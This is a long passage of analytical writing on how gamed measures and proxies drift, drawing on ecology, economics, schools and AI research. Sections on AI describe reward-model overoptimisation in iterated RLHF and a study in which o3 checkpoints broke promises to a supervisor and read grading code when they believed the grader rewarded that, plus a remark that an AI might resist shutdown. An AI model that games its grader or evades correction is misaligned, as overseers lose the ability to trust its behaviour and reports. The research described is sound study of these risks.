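Four weeks is a short time for judging whether a habit has stuck. Gneezy and Rustichini reply that parents took only two or three weeks to change their behaviour when the fine was introduced, so they could have changed it back just as fast. That is reasonable if parents changed because the fine gave them information, but people may lose a scruple faster than they recover one. The result is also harder to interpret because some parents may have expected the fine to return. The centres gave no reason for ending it,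 and managers told any parent who asked that it had been a trial and that the results were under review.

Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020) tried to repeat the result in *Is a Fine Still a Price?* but failed. They used a different method, describing the situation to people in online surveys and asking how they would behave. Fines reduced the lateness that people predicted for themselves, and their answers returned to the starting level once the fine ended. The researchers also saw little sign that the fine had changed people's moral judgement of lateness. What people say they would do is weaker evidence than what parents did, and surveys may miss the kind of habit that matters here. Still, the day-care study is one small field experiment and the surveys conflict with it, so it shows that hysteresis in human behaviour is possible but gives little evidence of how often it happens.

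### How common thresholds are

Ecologists once expected to find thresholds like the lake's in many places. In 2020 a group of them tested this using 36 meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies. These contained 4,601 measurements, from field experiments and observations, of how natural communities responded to pressures such as warming, fertiliser and fishing. If thresholds were common, responses should vary much more once the pressure was strong enough to push some communities past one, and they should fall into two separate groups.

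The response changed as the pressure grew in 23 of the 36 cases. But the variation changed significantly in only eight, and only three of those changes were in the way expected from a threshold. The responses did not form two groups in any of the 36 cases. Effects mostly grew gradually with pressure, and some small pressures had very large effects.

The finding does not show that thresholds are rare. When the same researchers ran their tests on simulated data with built-in thresholds, moderate random noise was enough to hide them. Other ecologists replied that pooling data makes this worse, because a hundred lakes that each flip at a different nutrient level will look like a gradual trend when plotted together. They pointed to well-documented thresholds in particular ecosystems and argued that managers should allow for a threshold even when they cannot locate it. The experiments were also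 short, rarely lasting more than some tens of generations. The finding still counts against assuming a threshold wherever there is pressure and damage.

A 2023 study challenges the model more directly, because it concerns shallow lakes, the textbook case of two stable states. It used 2,986 summer averages from 902 lakes in Denmark and North America, measuring nutrients and chlorophyll, a green pigment that indicates how much algae the water contains. In any one year, the link between nutrients and algae was loose enough to allow for two states. When the researchers averaged each lake over several years, the link tightened, and over five years nutrients explained more than 80% of the differences in algae. Simulated lakes with two states split more clearly into two groups as the averages lengthened, but the real lakes formed a single group. Only 99 lakes had enough data for five-year averages,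 and the study compared many lakes at different nutrient levels, whereas the cleanest test would follow one lake as its nutrient levels rose and then fell. Still, the result casts doubt on two stable states as a general rule, even for shallow lakes.

The researchers also collected evidence on what happened after people removed fish. Where nobody had also cut the nutrients, the water tended to turn murky again within five to ten years. Early observers had mistaken a temporary improvement for a permanent change. Ecologists have not settled whether shallow lakes have two states, and *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, a review of methods for predicting such shifts, still lists them as a classic example.

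Part of the disagreement arises because hysteresis is hard to tell from delay. Fish live for years and phosphorus stays in the mud, so fish and plants may take 10 to 15 years to respond to cleaner water. Five years after nutrients fall, a lake that is merely slow to recover would still be murky, as would a lake with hysteresis, but only the slow lake would clear without further help. Walker and Meyers (2004) compiled a database of ecological shifts largely to separate systems that have two stable states from systems that have only one, because managers need to treat them differently. They should keep nutrients low and wait for a slow lake to clear, but waiting won't clear a lake that is stuck in the murky state.

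The same ambiguity affects the day-care centres, where the count stopped after four weeks, and will affect most institutional reforms. If teachers are still drilling pupils two years after a government abolishes a test, they may be stuck in the habit, or they may be using up old lesson plans.

### When an institution would behave like the lake

To apply the model to the city's police, let *x* be the amount of effort spent gaming the crime figures. The bonuses are the outside pressure *a*. Audits, complaints and officers who refuse to take part reduce gaming, and *b* is their combined strength. Recycling is any process by which gaming leads to more gaming. Commanders with flattering figures win promotion and choose deputies who work as they do, while honest commanders look worse every year until they join in or leave.

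The police get stuck as the lake does only if, at some level of gaming, each addition generates new gaming faster than audits and refusals remove it. If officers copy one another but the feedback is weaker than this, the force resembles the lake with *p* equal to 2, which recovers smoothly as the pressure eases.

The feedback also has to continue after the bonuses end. In the lake, recycling comes from fish and mud, and it continues whatever happens to the inflow. In the police force, the feedback may depend on the bonuses. If officers copy each other only because gaming pays, abolishing the bonuses reduces *r* along with *a*, and the force recovers more easily than the model predicts. If the officers who gamed the target hold the senior posts and have forgotten how to run the force any other way, abolishing the bonuses leaves *r* unchanged. Two institutions with the same target and the same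 amount of gaming could therefore respond quite differently to the same reform.

People can also change an institution's constants. Once somebody understands the problem, a city can hire outside auditors or replace its commanders. Nothing within a lake can change its constants in this way, which is the main reason to expect institutions to be more reversible than lakes. But the people inside an institution can also act on what they understand, and commanders who owe their careers to the figures have a strong reason to keep auditors out.

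In these terms, the argument for lock-in is that *b* falls as the drift goes on and people lose understanding and leverage. The lake model does not support that claim, since it treats *b* as a constant. But it does show that *b* need not fall to zero for lock-in to occur, since in the example a drop of about a third was enough to make cutting the pressure useless.

One observation rarely settles whether a real institution works this way. Scheffer and colleagues warn that neither a sudden shift nor a known feedback proves that a system has two stable states, because a system with only one can show both. They consider the evidence strongest when repeated shifts, direct study of the mechanism and a model all support the same conclusion. For an institution, the most useful test would compare the amount of gaming at the same level of reward before and after a period of higher rewards, allowing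 enough years for old habits to fade before the second measurement. Few institutions could make that comparison, because it requires an independent measure of gaming from before rewards rose.

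## When repeated correction keeps up with optimisation

A city that regrets bonuses tied to crime figures can abolish them, but institutions more often keep the incentives and change what they measure. They add a target for whatever people have been neglecting, then revise the targets again when something else suffers. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out mathematically when this succeeds. In the paper's model, an overseer can change the world only through a powerful machine, and can tell the machine about only some of what matters.

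### What happens to the things a proxy omits

*L* numbers describe the world, one for each feature the overseer cares about. The overseer's utility, a single number for how good things are, rises with every feature. Resources are limited, so raising some features can require lowering others, and each feature has a minimum value. The machine receives a proxy that depends on only *J* of the features, where *J* < *L*. It then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as the resources allow.

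Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process converges, every omitted feature ends at its minimum value. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly, which would free some resources without changing the proxy. It could then use those resources to increase a feature that the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy, so the machine could not have finished optimising.

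In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth gives an example in which people care about happiness, *x*, and beauty, *y*. Neither can fall below zero, and true utility is *x* + *y*. The resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, so each extra unit of a feature takes twice the resources of the one before. The world starts at (3, 3), which uses 16 of the 20 units of resources. The best attainable state has both features at about 3.32, for a utility of 6.64. But beauty is hard to measure, so people tell a machine to maximise happiness alone. The table shows what happens if the machine wastes nothing, first using the spare resources and then reducing beauty to free more.

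| Stage | Happiness *x* (the proxy) | Beauty *y* | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| Utility back at its starting level | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| Beauty down to 1 | 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

At first, pursuing the proxy brings utility close to the best possible. After that, each gain in happiness sacrifices more beauty than the last. If happiness rises at a steady speed, utility stays at or above its starting level for four-fifths of the run, then falls by 1.75 in the final fifth. Davidson expected gradual harm to leave people time to respond. Here they would have plenty of time but see little sign of harm until near the end. A different formula for the trade-off would change this timing.

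### How general the result is

Driving some features to their minimum values is not always disastrous, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition called compactness. Roughly, it means that a large enough change to the world in any direction is either infeasible or bad. They prove that under this condition, optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level, provided that the minimum value of an omitted feature is low enough.

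Neth objects that the floor may not be low enough. If the world starts at (2, 2), with a utility of 4, maximising happiness still raises utility to 4.25. If beauty could fall to −10, utility would end near −5.7. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) noticed this dependence on a very bad region before the paper appeared. Neth also objects that compactness excludes any utility function with a worst possible value. Squeezing *x* + *y* into a scale from 0 to 1 doesn't change which states are better or which corner the proxy leads to, but compactness no longer holds.

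He proposes two replacements:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every attainable state with the highest true utility, at least one omitted feature is above its floor. Maximising the proxy then misses the best outcome.
- **Actual Balance:** some omitted feature is above its floor today, and every attainable state with that feature at its floor is worse than today. Maximising the proxy then leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing.

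In the example, Minimal Balance holds from either starting point, while Actual Balance holds from (3, 3) but not from (2, 2). Actual Balance is more useful for judging a real institution because it depends only on whether completely losing something unmeasured would be worse than the present. For a school that rewards test scores, the unmeasured thing might be curiosity. Neither condition specifies how soon the harm arrives.

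### Changing the proxy partway

Suppose people notice the problem at (4, 2) and tell the machine to maximise beauty instead. It retraces its path, passes through the best state at (3.32, 3.32) and, if nobody intervenes again, continues to (0, 4.25), where utility is back down to 4.25. People have to keep correcting the machine because each correction only replaces one fixed proxy with another.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show how repeated correction can work. They define a feature's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it. At regular intervals, the overseer looks at the world and builds a new proxy from the *J* most sensitive features, valuing them as the overseer really does and treating the others as fixed at their present levels. Utility then rises in every interval, under these conditions:

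- Compactness holds, and utility and costs change smoothly. Utility is concave and cost is convex, which roughly means that further units of a feature never become more valuable or cheaper as they accumulate.
- The machine is efficient, so it lowers an omitted feature only to raise one in the proxy.
- The *J* chosen features are strictly more sensitive than the rest.
- The machine moves slowly enough that, between checks, it stays in the region where a higher proxy means higher utility.
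- The overseer can still replace the proxy or switch the machine off.

The guaranteed gains stop when the top *J* + 1 features are equally sensitive, which may happen before the best state is reached. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can guarantee reaching that state only if the machine leaves every omitted feature exactly as it was. Without the efficiency condition they can guarantee nothing, because a machine might destroy a lot of beauty for a tiny gain in happiness, so the overseer's safest choice is to switch it off at once.

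In Neth's example, the overseer asks the machine for whichever feature is scarcer. When happiness is at 4 and beauty is at 2, a unit of resources spent on beauty adds four times as much utility as one spent on happiness, so the overseer switches to beauty and stops the machine when the two features are equal. How soon the overseer must return depends on the machine's speed, because utility stays above 6 only until beauty reaches 4. That takes two months if beauty rises by one unit a month, but six days if it rises by ten.

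*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches the related conclusion that a capable enough maximiser brings about a catastrophe unless its proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about what people want. A sufficiently limited maximiser can still improve on the present with a modest amount of information. Both results suggest that correction could work for years and then fail because the optimiser had improved, even if the people correcting it had become no worse at it.

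### What the overseer has to know

Neth thinks the updating result assumes away the problem, because an overseer who met its requirements would hardly need a proxy. Any feature might become the most sensitive, so the overseer must in principle be able to measure all of them and know how much each contributes to true utility.

The objection is right about features that nobody can judge, but too strong for many others. The model limits what people can write into the machine's objective, and they may know more than they can write down. An experienced examiner who reads a few hundred essays closely may see what a national test leaves out. Correction can work when people can judge what they can't specify, if such examiners still exist.

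In Neth's own suggestion, "chill optimization", people pursue the best proxy they have, stop when things get worse, build a better proxy and try again. This requires less knowledge, because they need to know only whether true utility is going up or down. In the example, they would stop at about 6.58. Neth grants that even the direction may be hard to know, since harm can be delayed and a decline can have other causes. Institutions may also have legal reasons to carry on, and an AI system might not let people switch it off.

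Frequent checks do not help if they all miss the same problem. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) construct a program that can solve ten tasks but scores zero because it is too slow for the test's time limit. Each update makes the program fast at one task and unable to do another. After five updates it scores five, and an automatic check has correctly approved each update as an improvement in the score, but the program can now solve only five tasks. No cheating is involved, and a single test with a longer time limit would have exposed the loss.

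Moser and colleagues therefore recommend an occasional, more generous test alongside the routine one. They leave open how fast the drift could grow if the system adapted to the timing of those tests.

### When a correction comes too late

The updating result also assumes that the machine can undo what it has done. In Neth's example it always can: even at (4.25, 0), switching to a new proxy restores all the beauty.

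Suppose beauty in the example cannot rise again once it falls below 1, perhaps because nobody is left who knows how to make beautiful things. A correction at (4, 2) still leads to the best state, with a utility of 6.64, but after beauty has fallen below 1, no choice of proxy can raise utility above 5.17. That loss is permanent, which makes it worse than hysteresis. The proxy also gives little warning, because happiness rises by only about 4% between the state that people can still fully correct and the threshold.

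An experiment on language models produced something similar. Developers often train a model on human feedback. They ask people to choose between pairs of answers, train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices, and then train the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a proxy for human judgement. When answers start to score well because of its mistakes, developers can collect new comparisons and retrain it. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of this on a small language model, with a much larger reward model in place of the human judges.

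Wolf and colleagues found that correction worked when they reset the language model to its original state at the start of every round and trained the proxy on all the comparisons collected so far. The gap between the proxy and the judge narrowed, although the gains shrank after three rounds and a little over-optimisation remained after four. When each round instead continued from the previous round's model, the model exploited the proxy again in the second round and did not recover. Its average score from the judge stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though they kept retraining the proxy. They attribute this to prolonged training, which had made the model's answers less varied. Mixing the old and new models helped on average but did not fix the worst cases.

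A better proxy was not enough by itself, and the reliable remedy was to go back to a saved copy. A school system cannot restore its teachers to an earlier state in this way. However, four rounds with a small model do not establish that the damage was permanent, and a larger reward model improved the results of mixing.

### When the system learns what its grader wants

The judge in that experiment was fixed, and the language model could not affect it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell likewise let the overseer see the state of the world directly at each check. Real overseers rely on measurements, and a system under pressure to score well may learn to satisfy whoever is measuring.

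*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding outputs that a grader, usually an automatic one, scores highly. A model that pursues the grader's approval and one that follows its developers' intentions behave alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. To tell them apart, the researchers gave models false beliefs. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

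They tried this on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved early and late in a training run that included no safety training. The early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader wanted the task finished, and 24% when it believed the grader wanted honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The 87% was close to its rate before it read any of the documents, so the belief that the grader wanted honesty made it honest.

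Tests on harmless coding-style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, supported the same conclusion. Over the run, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, developers and an invented European law, while its preferences among those three changed comparatively little. Versions of the model also searched for or read the grading program, in up to a third of attempts on some tests.

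An overseer who began rewarding honesty would apparently get it from such a model, so in one sense correction still works. But the overseer would learn much less from seeing honest behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, warns that training against bad behaviour may change only what a model believes its grader rewards. The updating result holds only if the overseer can see which features are getting worse, and a model like this has learned to look good on whatever it thinks the overseer is checking.

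The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the trend was weak or mixed on some of them. No model in the study stopped its developers from changing the grader. The researchers also exposed the behaviour with a method the model had not been trained to satisfy, which offers some support for recovery. Højmark and colleagues are unsure how long their method will keep working, because a more capable model might recognise the implanted beliefs and hide its preferences.

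## Whether a gamed measure discredits itself

A model that behaves well only because it expects a grader to reward it makes good grades less informative. This could limit the damage, because people who rely on a gamed measure make worse decisions, notice the problem and stop using the measure. Gaming it then brings no benefit, so people give it up. If this always worked, no proxy could drift far from its goal for long, and nobody would need to organise a reform.

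In Hanoi, a gamed measure did discredit itself, but only after it had caused harm, and abandoning it caused more. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) describes how French colonial officials who feared an outbreak of plague in 1902 paid residents for dead rats. When the corpses became a nuisance, the officials asked for tails instead, at one cent each, and thousands came in. Nothing in the count of tails revealed a problem, which came to light only when people began to see live rats without tails running around the city. Some residents also started breeding rats. After the officials ended the scheme, the breeders released their now worthless rats, and the rat population surged.

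### Spence's signalling model

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gives the standard account of why people rely on such measures. Employers cannot see how productive an applicant will be, so they look for a signal, something visible that applicants can acquire with money or effort. Spence's example is education, which in his model teaches nothing useful but can still help employers choose if more productive people find it easier to acquire.

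Suppose half of all workers produce 1 and the other half produce 2. Reaching education level *y* costs a less productive worker *y* in money and effort, and a more productive worker *y*/2. Employers pay 2 to anyone who has reached level 1.5, and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who got the education would net 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, less than the 1 available without it. A more productive worker would net 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, more than the 1 available without it. Only the more productive workers get the education, so employers find that their rule works and keep it. Any requirement between 1 and 2 would sort the workers equally well.

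Now suppose a new technology cuts both costs by 90%. The table gives each worker's pay after subtracting the cost of the signal.

| Situation | Less productive worker with the signal | More productive worker with the signal | Either worker without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original costs | 0.50 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| Costs fall by 90% | 1.85 | 1.93 | 1.00 |
| Employers then lower pay to match average output | 1.35 | 1.43 | 1.00 |

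Once the signal is easy to acquire, everyone acquires it. Employers then pay 2 for workers who produce 1.5 on average, so they lose an average of 0.5 per worker. Eventually they find out and lower pay to 1.5. The self-limiting argument is right in that employers don't go on overpaying.

The requirement may survive, though. In the last row of the table everyone still gets the education, because employers would assume that a worker without it produces only 1. Since everyone has it, no employer discovers that the assumption is wrong. Spence showed that a job requirement can persist this way while conveying no information. Lowering the cost of the signal makes such a requirement easier to sustain. At the original costs, a requirement of 1.5 could not have persisted without conveying information, because less productive workers would have refused to meet it.

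Employers might instead require more education. Since both costs fell in the same proportion, a requirement between 10 and 20 would separate the workers again, and those who met it would spend as much as before on ten times as much education. John and colleagues call this escalation, and they find it in pregnancy. Mothers' bodies evolved to treat a hormone as a sign that an embryo was viable, embryos evolved to produce more of it, and mothers evolved to require more, until embryos were producing enormous amounts.

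Escalation fails if the technology makes the signal equally easy for everybody to produce. Any requirement worth meeting for a strong worker is then worth meeting for a weak one, so no requirement can separate them. AI may not have this effect on writing. Bo Cowgill, discussing his forthcoming paper *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, argues that AI can blur the difference between strong and weak applicants under some conditions and sharpen it under others.

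### Job applications after ChatGPT

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) has unusually good data for testing this. The data come from Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short letter. They cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024, and ChatGPT was released roughly midway through, in November 2022. Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score the letters from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely each one addressed the particular job. They also knew how long most applicants took to apply after opening the job post, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

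In that earlier period the letters worked as a signal, as education does in Spence's model. Applicants who spent longer on their letters tailored them more closely, and those who wrote better letters did better work. Among the applicants hired, each extra point on the letter's score went with a 1.7-percentage-point higher chance of finishing the job with a five-star rating. A letter one standard deviation better raised an applicant's chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by $25.67, on jobs that mostly cost between $30 and $250.

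The average score then rose from 5.2 to 7.5, and letters from the website's own AI-writing tool averaged 11.9. Among the AI-written letters, applicants who had spent longer had lower scores. By the spring of 2024, a better letter no longer predicted a five-star job. Employers had begun to adjust long before that. Before ChatGPT, a letter three points better raised the chance of being hired by 30% to 40%. This advantage began shrinking soon after ChatGPT came out, and it fell to about 10% after the website introduced its tool in April 2023. Employers adjusted without a regulator's warning, even though they could not see who had used the tool.

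Employers still relied on letters to some extent, however. In the last months of the data, a letter one standard deviation better was worth $14.85 to them, although letter quality no longer seemed to predict anything. Employers may have been slow to learn, or letters may have kept a little predictive value that Galdin and Silbert could not detect in that period's 1,659 hires.

Individual applicants could also still gain from the tool. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same website and found that access to the tool raised the chance of an employer responding and improved weaker writers' letters the most. *Labor market signals* (2026) also found that AI helped weaker applicants most, but it didn't get them more interviews because it mainly improved standard passages that matter less to recruiters. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI placed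 more value on good letters that people had written themselves, which would help only if recruiters could keep identifying those letters.

Galdin and Silbert then simulated the earlier market without letters. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. They had little else to judge by, because reputation and the other visible facts about an applicant explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. These figures come from a model, and nobody has observed a change that large in actual hiring.

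The simulated losses fell mostly on workers, whose total gains from the market dropped by 4%. Employers came out very slightly ahead because they hired less able workers but also paid them less. This poses a problem for the self-limiting argument, which explains why employers would stop trusting a bad signal, because here they had almost no financial reason to find a better one. Able applicants did have a reason to want a better signal, but they do not decide how employers choose.

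### Who pays for a bad measure

Self-correction therefore depends a great deal on who is harmed by the measure's errors. John and colleagues look for a common pattern in proxies from brains, companies and animal courtship. They argue that higher stakes increase the pressure pushing a proxy away from its goal, and that this pressure meets resistance when whoever relies on the proxy also suffers from its errors.

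Suppose a company rewards its sales staff for the number of telephone calls they make. Staff can cut calls short to fit in more, and sales fall. The sales managers answer for sales, so they have a reason to change the measure. If they don't, the company loses money, and its directors have a reason to replace them. If the directors don't act either, the company may go bankrupt. John and colleagues call this a proxy cascade, in which pressure at the top limits how far the proxies at each lower level can drift.

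Natural selection can also turn animals away from a gamed signal. In some species of fish and birds, females prefer redder males, because the red comes from pigments that healthy males can more easily spare. Some male fish make a substitute pigment that may use fewer resources, and some male birds have feathers whose structure makes them look more colourful without extra pigment. But females that choose badly tend to leave weaker offspring, so selection should favour females that look for signs harder to fake. Biologists disagree about how well this works.

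A cascade can keep its lower proxies only as close to the goal as its top proxy is. Markets give a company good reason to make its call targets serve its profits, but they do much less to make profits serve society, as John and colleagues acknowledge with the example of pollution. Christiano's scenario is largely about that top level. Bankruptcy also works by letting better-run companies replace a failed one, and there is no other economy to replace one that has drifted.

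Selective American universities do suffer some of the effects of a bad admissions measure, because they have to teach the students they admit. In 2020 most of them stopped requiring scores from the SAT or ACT, the two national entrance exams, which the pandemic had made difficult to sit. Leton (2026) reports in *Columbia becomes last Ivy to reinstate standardized test scores requirement post-COVID* (*Columbia Spectator*) that in June 2026 Columbia became the last of the eight Ivy League universities to bring the requirement back, for students applying in 2027–28. A multi-year faculty review had found that scores helped predict how well students would do, and Princeton, Cornell and Yale had found much the same. In September, Notre Dame announced the same change in *Notre Dame to reinstate standardized testing requirement for fall 2028 applicants* (Notre Dame News).

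The universities did this even though optional testing had made their admitted students look stronger. Applicants generally sent scores only when the scores would help, so the published figure could rise without the class being any stronger. At Columbia, 61% of the students admitted in 2023 had sent scores, and their median SAT was 1540, compared with 1505 for students admitted in 2019.

Universities' return to admissions tests is good evidence that institutions can go back to a measure after several years without it, and that they don't need a scandal or new law to do so. It is weaker evidence that institutions abandon gamed measures, because most of the universities had dropped the tests for other reasons. The return was also fairly easy, because the exams still existed and the universities could compare applicants' scores with how those students later performed.

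The University of California has found it harder to decide. Its governing board removed the SAT from admissions in 2020, and a review is due by June 2027, according to LAist's *A new review of the SAT at University of California is coming* (2026). Daily Bruin's *UC’s consideration of standardized testing return raises preparedness questions* (2026) reports that more than 3,000 science, technology and mathematics faculty members had signed a letter in May asking the university to reconsider. They were worried about students' mathematics, writing and verbal reasoning.

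In September, administrators replied with figures of their own, telling the board that more students at UCLA, one of its campuses, were staying on and graduating than before the change (Daily Bruin, *UC Regents discuss standardized testing amid calls to reinstate requirements*, 2026). In November, two researchers told the board that students at UCLA and Berkeley had become less well prepared, though admissions had become more diverse (Daily Bruin, *UC Regents hear research on standardized testing requirements, diversity*, 2026).

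Because a university marks its own students, its graduation rate can rise when students learn more or when lecturers ask less of them. The board also wants both well-prepared students and diversity from admissions, so better evidence about preparation would not settle how much diversity to give up for better preparation.

AI benchmarks, the standard problem sets developers use to compare models, stop being useful much sooner than entrance exams do. The research group Epoch AI runs a mathematics benchmark called FrontierMath. When it launched the hardest level, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported that month in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning the best scores were too close to the maximum to distinguish between strong models.

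Retiring the test was easy because anyone could see that scores were close to the maximum. They had risen because the models had become far better at mathematics. Gaming would have been harder to spot. A model that had memorised leaked answers to half the problems might have scored a believable 50%, and people would have needed fresh problems to detect the memorisation. Replacing a saturated test also gets harder each time, because somebody has to write problems that the best models cannot solve and still be able to mark the answers.

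### Where the check fails

The people who rely on a measure sometimes prefer it inflated. A state education department that publishes inflated test scores can take credit for them. Universities also benefit from generous grades, which please their students even though employers learn less from them. John and colleagues recount that when Princeton tried to restrain grade inflation by itself, no other university followed, students began to rate Princeton lower, and it eventually gave up. Princeton had recognized the problem, but acting first put it at a disadvantage.

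A measure can also bring about what it predicts. John and colleagues explain this with an argument from the biologist Ronald Fisher about peacocks. Suppose long tails have stopped indicating good health, but most peahens still prefer them. A peahen that chose a short-tailed mate would have short-tailed sons, and other peahens would reject them. She will have more grandchildren if she chooses a long-tailed mate. University rankings may work similarly, if strong applicants choose highly ranked universities and so help to keep them strong. People who rely on such a measure make decisions that turn out well for them, so they have no reason to lose faith in it, even if everyone would be better off with a different one.

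Often nobody has anything to compare the measure with. Employers in Spence's model do, because they eventually learn how productive each worker is. Galdin and Silbert could tell that letters had lost their value because the website recorded what happened after the hiring. If the star ratings had been inflated as well, employers might have seen excellent letters followed by excellent reviews and concluded that the letters were still reliable. The results of schools, courts and police forces are harder to check than whether a website someone has paid for works, because much of what these institutions are meant to achieve takes years to appear or never appears in one place. Even where a better measure is possible, it may cost more than any single user would gain from it, which is another reason John and colleagues expect poor proxies to persist.

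When the users of a proxy cannot see for themselves whether the goal is being met, they therefore need an independent measure to correct the proxy. Without one, they can suffer from a bad proxy for years and blame something else.

### The state of independent measurement

Governments produce many of the independent measures that societies depend on, and several important ones were in trouble by 2025. In American schools the main one is the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tests samples of pupils across the country. Teachers and schools are not rewarded for its results, so researchers can use it to check whether a rise in a state's own test scores reflects learning. In March 2025 the Education Department cut the statistics centre that runs it from about 100 employees to three. The following month the assessment's governing board cancelled more than a dozen tests planned for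 the next seven years, including some in science and writing, but kept the reading and mathematics tests that federal law requires. Contractors do much of the testing work, so the assessment could continue, but with very few people in government who knew how to supervise it.

In 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which measures American prices and employment, also stopped collecting prices in Lincoln, Provo and Buffalo and reduced its sample elsewhere because it lacked resources. In August President Trump dismissed its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, hours after the bureau published weak employment figures, which he called rigged without giving evidence. The bureau's figures become less independent if the risk of being fired over bad news gives statisticians a reason to prefer good news. However, the dismissal does not show that anyone altered a number afterwards, and many career staff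 work on each release using published methods.

People have also become less likely to answer the questions. In the early 2010s, about 90% of the households that the American government approached for its monthly employment survey took part, but by 2025 fewer than 70% did. The response rate for Britain's Labour Force Survey, which the government uses to calculate unemployment, fell from nearly 50% to about 17% over the ten years to 2023.

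A low response rate matters most if the people who stay silent differ from those who answer. Suppose 5% of people are unemployed, and they are a fifth less likely than everyone else to respond. The survey's estimate of unemployment would then be about 4%. Statisticians can adjust for differences they know about, such as age and region, but they must guess more when most people do not reply.

Britain has made some repairs. In October 2023 the Office for National Statistics stopped publishing its usual estimates from the survey because it did not trust them. It brought back interviews in people's homes and enlarged the sample, and the response rate partly recovered. In June 2025 an official review by Robert Devereux, a former senior civil servant, blamed many of the agency's problems on its leaders' choices, and the agency published a plan to rebuild its main economic surveys. The statisticians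 had noticed the failure themselves, said so publicly, and still knew how to run a better survey.

However, money and staff cannot fill a gap in the record. The Bureau of Labor Statistics did not carry out its household survey during the American government shutdown in October 2025 and cannot collect the data now, so the country has no official unemployment rate for that month.

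## Reversal by legislation in American school testing

Before the national assessment lost most of its federal staff in 2025, researchers had used it to check one of the largest target regimes any democracy has tried. The No Child Left Behind Act, which President George W. Bush signed in January 2002, attached penalties to test scores in public schools throughout the United States. Congress replaced it in December 2015. Optimists about proxy drift have this kind of repair in mind, where politicians undo a national target by passing an ordinary law.

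### How the law worked

Every state had to test pupils in reading and mathematics each year from grade 3 to grade 8 (roughly ages 8 to 14) and once in high school. States wrote their own tests and chose their own pass mark, called proficiency. They also set yearly targets for the share of pupils who had to reach it, rising to 100% by 2014. A school missed the target if its pupils as a whole, or any sizeable group of them, such as Black pupils, poor pupils or pupils with disabilities, fell short. At least 95% of each group had to sit the test, so that schools could not keep weak pupils at home.

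Penalties fell on schools that took federal money for disadvantaged pupils, a little over half of all public schools, and they grew with each further miss:

| Years of missing the target | What followed |
|---|---|
| 2 | Pupils could transfer to another public school |
| 3 | The district also had to offer free tutoring |
| 4 | The district had to take a step such as replacing staff or the curriculum |
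| 5 | The district had to plan a restructuring |
| 6 | The district had to carry it out, for example by replacing most of the staff or turning the school into a charter school |

States therefore assessed their own performance, and they had good reason to be generous. But Congress also required them to take part in the national assessment every two years, which gave researchers an independent measure of reading and mathematics in every state.

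### What the pressure achieved

No Child Left Behind applied to every state, so there were no unaffected states for comparison. Dee and Jacob (2011), in *The impact of No Child Left Behind on student achievement*, instead used the states that had already introduced similar systems in the 1990s, because the federal law changed less there. They compared how far national-assessment scores departed from their earlier trend after 2002 in those states and in states that had no such system before.

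By 2007 the law had raised fourth-grade mathematics scores in the newly affected states by 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 59th percentile. Eighth-grade mathematics also improved, mainly among low achievers, but fourth-grade reading did not. The two groups of states may have differed in other ways, and the law also put some pressure on the comparison states, which would make the estimate too low. Still, teachers had little reason to coach pupils for the national assessment, so the mathematics gain was probably real learning.

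*The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Students, Teachers, and Schools* (Dee and Jacob, 2010) found similar mathematics gains for strong and weak pupils, even though schools had an incentive to concentrate on those just below the pass mark. Teachers reported that pupils' attendance, punctuality and intellectual interest improved. Districts also spent nearly $600 more per pupil, without a matching increase in federal money, so some of the gain may have come from the spending rather than the threat of penalties.

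### What it distorted

Dee and Jacob found that teachers moved time from science and social studies to the tested subjects, particularly reading. On their evidence, this was a poor use of the time, since they found no gain in reading. In a national survey by the Center on Education Policy, a research group, 44% of districts said they had cut time for other subjects or activities in elementary schools since the law began. The cuts came to about half an hour a day. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, an optimiser drives whatever the proxy omits to its minimum. Schools reduced the time for untested subjects but kept it well above the minimum.

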